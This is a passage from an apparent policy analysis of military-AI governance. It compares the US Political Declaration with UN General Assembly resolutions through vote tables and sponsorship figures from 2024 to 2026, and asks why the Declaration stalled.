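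Before deployment, officers should learn when the tool tends to fail and practise questioning its recommendations (G). They should take appropriate care when using it (E), and the army should be able to detect a malfunction and withdraw the tool (J). If the software keeps learning from new data, monitoring must continue. The government should also release appropriate information about how it implements the measures, though it could reasonably keep the details of a targeting system secret.

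The Declaration leaves the hardest operational choices to the army. It does not set an acceptable error rate or a minimum time for human review. An officer who has to assess forty recommendations an hour has ninety seconds for each, and the Declaration does not directly address whether that is enough. Humanitarian law requires the army to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take precautions in attack, whether or not the state has endorsed the Declaration.

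Resolution 79/239 calls for the same government to do much less to the software itself. It affirms that humanitarian and human rights law apply from the earliest design work, through any sale abroad, to the tool's retirement. It encourages the government to consider wider effects, such as whether faster targeting would give commanders on both sides less time to prevent a clash from escalating. The government could also send its views to the Secretary-General and share what it learned with developing countries.

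Resolution 80/58 gave the government three days in Geneva to discuss such tools with other states. The government's diplomats could also discuss them in the structured dialogue and propose a common standard for testing or human review there. Until other states agreed to a standard, the resolutions would not require the army to change the tool before fielding it.

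## How endorsing states voted and which track kept working

Governments can support both the Declaration and the UN resolutions. Nearly every state that endorsed the Declaration voted for the 2025 UN resolution, and most of them sponsored it. The main exception is the United States, which sponsored the 2024 resolution but voted against the 2025 one and suspended work on its own Declaration.

### The votes from 2024 to 2026

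The UN has 193 members. The table counts non-voting members separately from abstentions, because a state can miss a vote without having any view on the text.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 6 November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Full Assembly, 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | 27 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
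| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

Russia and North Korea cast the two votes against the draft resolution on military AI in the First Committee in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The United States voted in favour, as Klare (2025) confirms in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The UN General Assembly's summary of the December vote lists six fewer states in favour but no more against. Lower attendance probably explains the drop, since the full Assembly voted on Christmas Eve.

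In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting against. Argentina abstained, Ethiopia moved from abstaining to voting in favour, and Syria did not vote. The official record of these votes, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), gives 163 votes in favour, three fewer than Klare reported. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that the same states voted against and the same states abstained in the full Assembly on 1 December.

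On 30 October 2026, 171 states supported the third text in the First Committee, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. That is more than in any of the four earlier votes, and at most 22 members opposed the text, abstained or did not vote. The United States was probably among them, since it had stayed away from the Geneva exchanges in June.

### How the endorsing states voted

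The U.S. State Department's November 2023 list has 46 endorsing states. Kosovo is not a UN member, which leaves 45 with a vote. In the First Committee in November 2025, 44 of the 45 voted for the resolution and the United States voted against it.

The list is out of date, because 12 more states had joined by the end of 2024, bringing the total to 58. Public sources name at least six of them: Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia, Israel, New Zealand and the Dominican Republic, which CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) mentions. Five of the six voted for the 2025 resolution, and Israel voted against it. In total, 49 known endorsing states voted in favour and two voted against, and none abstained or missed the vote.

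Opposition was even lower in 2024, when none of the 45 voted against the first resolution or abstained on it in the First Committee, although a few may have missed the vote. Of the six later members, only Ethiopia abstained.

The First Committee also voted separately on 14 paragraphs of the 2025 text, which usually means that some states object to particular wording. The 44 endorsing states that supported the whole resolution did not oppose or abstain on any paragraph. The United States opposed eight, abstained on five and supported one. China, which has never endorsed the Declaration, voted for all 14. Most endorsing states therefore now vote with China on military AI at the UN, and against the United States, which wrote the Declaration. Ethiopia also supported the whole resolution, but abstained on seven paragraphs, including the one that set up the informal exchanges.

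### Sponsors, and supporters outside the Declaration

Sponsoring a resolution takes more commitment than voting for it, because a sponsor puts its name on the draft and often helps win over other governments. The 2025 resolution had 64 sponsors, including 41 from the State Department's 2023 list of endorsing states. The only states on that list that could have sponsored the resolution but did not were the United States, Liberia, Libya and Malawi. Ukraine and the Dominican Republic, which endorsed the Declaration later, also sponsored the resolution.

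Known endorsing states therefore made up about two-thirds of the sponsors but less than a third of the votes in favour. The other sponsors included Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. (Sponsorship does not quite guarantee a vote. Bolivia sponsored the resolution but is missing from every column of the final roll call.)

The group of sponsors did not noticeably shrink after losing the United States. In November 2024, the Dutch representative told the First Committee that more than 60 delegations were sponsoring the first resolution, about the same number as a year later. Endorsing states were still doing much of the work of building support at the UN, but without the United States, which had brought them together in the Declaration.

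Most of the 163 votes in favour in November 2025 came from states that had not endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2024, when the State Department last gave a total. There were at least 108 such states, including China and India, even if every endorsing state except the United States and Israel voted in favour. This broader support is the clearest advantage of the UN track, and it supports the sponsors' argument that the UN could bring in countries that the smaller groups had not reached.

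However, the 163 votes and 58 endorsements are not directly comparable, because a government gives up almost nothing by voting for a meeting in Geneva. Governments that endorse the Declaration say they will test their systems, train the people who use them and have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones. Some of the 108 might well refuse to promise that, and others may never have been seriously invited.

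### The split over nuclear command

Endorsing states were less united on resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. In it, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. The full Assembly adopted it on the same day as the second AI resolution, but by a much smaller margin, with 118 states in favour, nine against and 44 abstaining. The First Committee had voted similarly, by 115 to eight with 44 abstentions, according to Klare.

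The known endorsing states that voted against the resolution were the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. Russia, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states opposed it, while China, India and Pakistan did not. Britain and France had sponsored the AI resolution, so they evidently had no general objection to the UN discussing military AI. They probably objected to the UN making demands about nuclear forces.

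None of the other 42 states on the 2023 list voted against. But resolution 80/23 had 49 fewer supporters and 39 more abstentions than the AI resolution. Many of the abstentions probably came from endorsing states that rely on American nuclear protection, as most NATO members do.

The American vote on Resolution 80/23 does not necessarily contradict the US proposal for human control over nuclear decisions in the February 2023 version of the Declaration. That provision covered actions critical to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers command and communications systems more broadly and ties its demand for human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons. A government could keep a human in charge of every launch decision and still dislike that wording.

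The result of a third vote that day, on lethal autonomous weapons, was closer to that of the AI resolution, with 164 in favour, six against and seven abstentions. The United States and Israel again voted against, and Türkiye was the only state on the 2023 list to abstain. The weapons resolution mainly encouraged further talks and asked the expert group's members to finish their work.

The three votes suggest that states that agree to discuss military AI may divide once a UN text makes a demand of their own forces. The AI resolutions demand so little that they have hardly tested this, so their large majorities may not show how states would vote on a more demanding text.

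### The Declaration after 2024

At the end of 2024, work on the Declaration seemed to be going well, and its working groups were due to report to a second full meeting in 2025. There is no public sign that it took place.

In July 2026 Vestner and Cleobury wrote in Just Security that the United States had suspended its efforts on the Declaration "despite considerable traction among like-minded states". They give neither a date nor a reason. Pearson is less specific but also blames the Trump administration, which places the change after January 2025. Work had probably stopped by November 2025, when the United States explained its vote against the AI resolution without mentioning the Declaration. A more precise date would need evidence from the State Department or one of the working groups.

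The pledges remain in place although the process was suspended, and some endorsing states may still be following the ten measures. But they have lost the regular contact that was supposed to turn broad measures into shared practice. Four other governments had agreed to help lead the working groups, and any of them could in principle have called the next meeting, but none appears to have done so.

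### The UN exchanges and the A Coruña summit

The UN track kept to its schedule over the same period, and the informal exchanges took place in Geneva in June 2026. The United States chose not to attend, and Vestner and Cleobury call it the most notable absentee. Russia, which like the United States had voted against the paragraph that set up the meeting, attended and submitted a working paper. China also attended, along with researchers and companies from various countries. Russia and China, both major military powers, had never endorsed the US-launched Declaration, so the exchanges had a different membership from the Declaration's meetings.

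Participants discussed many of the issues covered at the REAIM summits and in the expert group on autonomous weapons, but according to Vestner and Cleobury the meeting was essentially about process. The meeting ended without agreed rules or the new UN forum that most states wanted. On the last day UNIDIR opened its new centre on AI, peace and security, and immediately afterwards held a two-day conference on AI, security and ethics.

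The First Committee would meet in October 2026, but states would not decide the future of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons until November. Many governments wanted to know the result before committing to another process. A working group proposed in October might overlap with the expert group, but the sponsors risked losing momentum if they waited.

The "structured dialogue" in the 2026 text looks like a compromise, since it continues the talks without creating the open-ended working group many states had favoured in Geneva. The sponsors may also have wanted a text that undecided governments could support, and with 171 votes they seem to have succeeded. In November states agreed to continue the talks on autonomous weapons, which removes one reason for waiting but increases the risk of overlap.

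The UN track has therefore kept working in the sense that states have continued to meet and agree on further meetings. In two years it has produced a report, three days of discussion and a plan for more talks, but no practical measures for armed forces.

REAIM also continued, but with less support. About 35 states backed the outcome text at the A Coruña summit in February 2026, while 57 governments had agreed to the call to action in The Hague three years earlier. The United States and China backed the 2023 text but not the 2026 one. The two texts differ, so the drop is only a rough measure of support for the summits themselves. Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last summit, until Kenya offered to host a fourth.

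### Why the Declaration stalled

The order of events could suggest that the UN track drew governments away from the Declaration. The Dutch and South Korean resolution came in late 2024, and the Declaration stalled soon afterwards. New endorsements had also been slowing. Eight states joined between mid-November 2023 and late March 2024, but only four more by the end of December.

The slowdown is weak evidence, however. It was visible before the sponsors submitted their draft in October 2024, and most of the governments that were easy to persuade had probably joined already. The Netherlands and South Korea had been preparing the resolution since early 2024, so some governments may have known a UN text was coming and waited for it. But none of the Declaration's known critics gave that as a reason, and the United States itself sponsored the resolution.

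The change of administration in Washington explains much more. The clearest evidence is the paragraph votes of November 2025, when the United States voted against the two paragraphs on which India abstained because of their references to human rights law. A year earlier, the United States had sponsored a resolution with similar wording. The 2025 text added a meeting in Geneva, but objections to that meeting cannot explain a vote against language the United States had recently supported.

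American opposition also went well beyond AI. In the same session of the First Committee, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which 168 states supported. It also cast the only votes against a paragraph about the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, and against two paragraphs in a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms. The Biden administration had sometimes voted with a small minority too, as in 2024, when the United States was one of five states to oppose a resolution on multilateralism in disarmament. But the lone vote against the Disarmament Commission's report suggests that the United States would have been wary of the UN even without a rival text on military AI.

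The United States also did not move its effort to other international texts on military AI. It suspended work on the Declaration, where it already had 57 partners, and declined to join the A Coruña text, which was also negotiated outside the UN. Competition from the UN track does not easily explain either decision.

The UN track probably did not stop the Declaration, but it may have given the other endorsing states less reason to restart it. After the United States stopped, they could have tried to keep the Declaration's meetings going, perhaps under Canada or Austria. But most of them were already sponsoring the UN resolution, and many also took part in REAIM, so they had other places to discuss military AI, and they had limited staff to send to meetings. Even without a UN alternative, many of them might have hesitated to take over an initiative that the United States had started and then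 abandoned.
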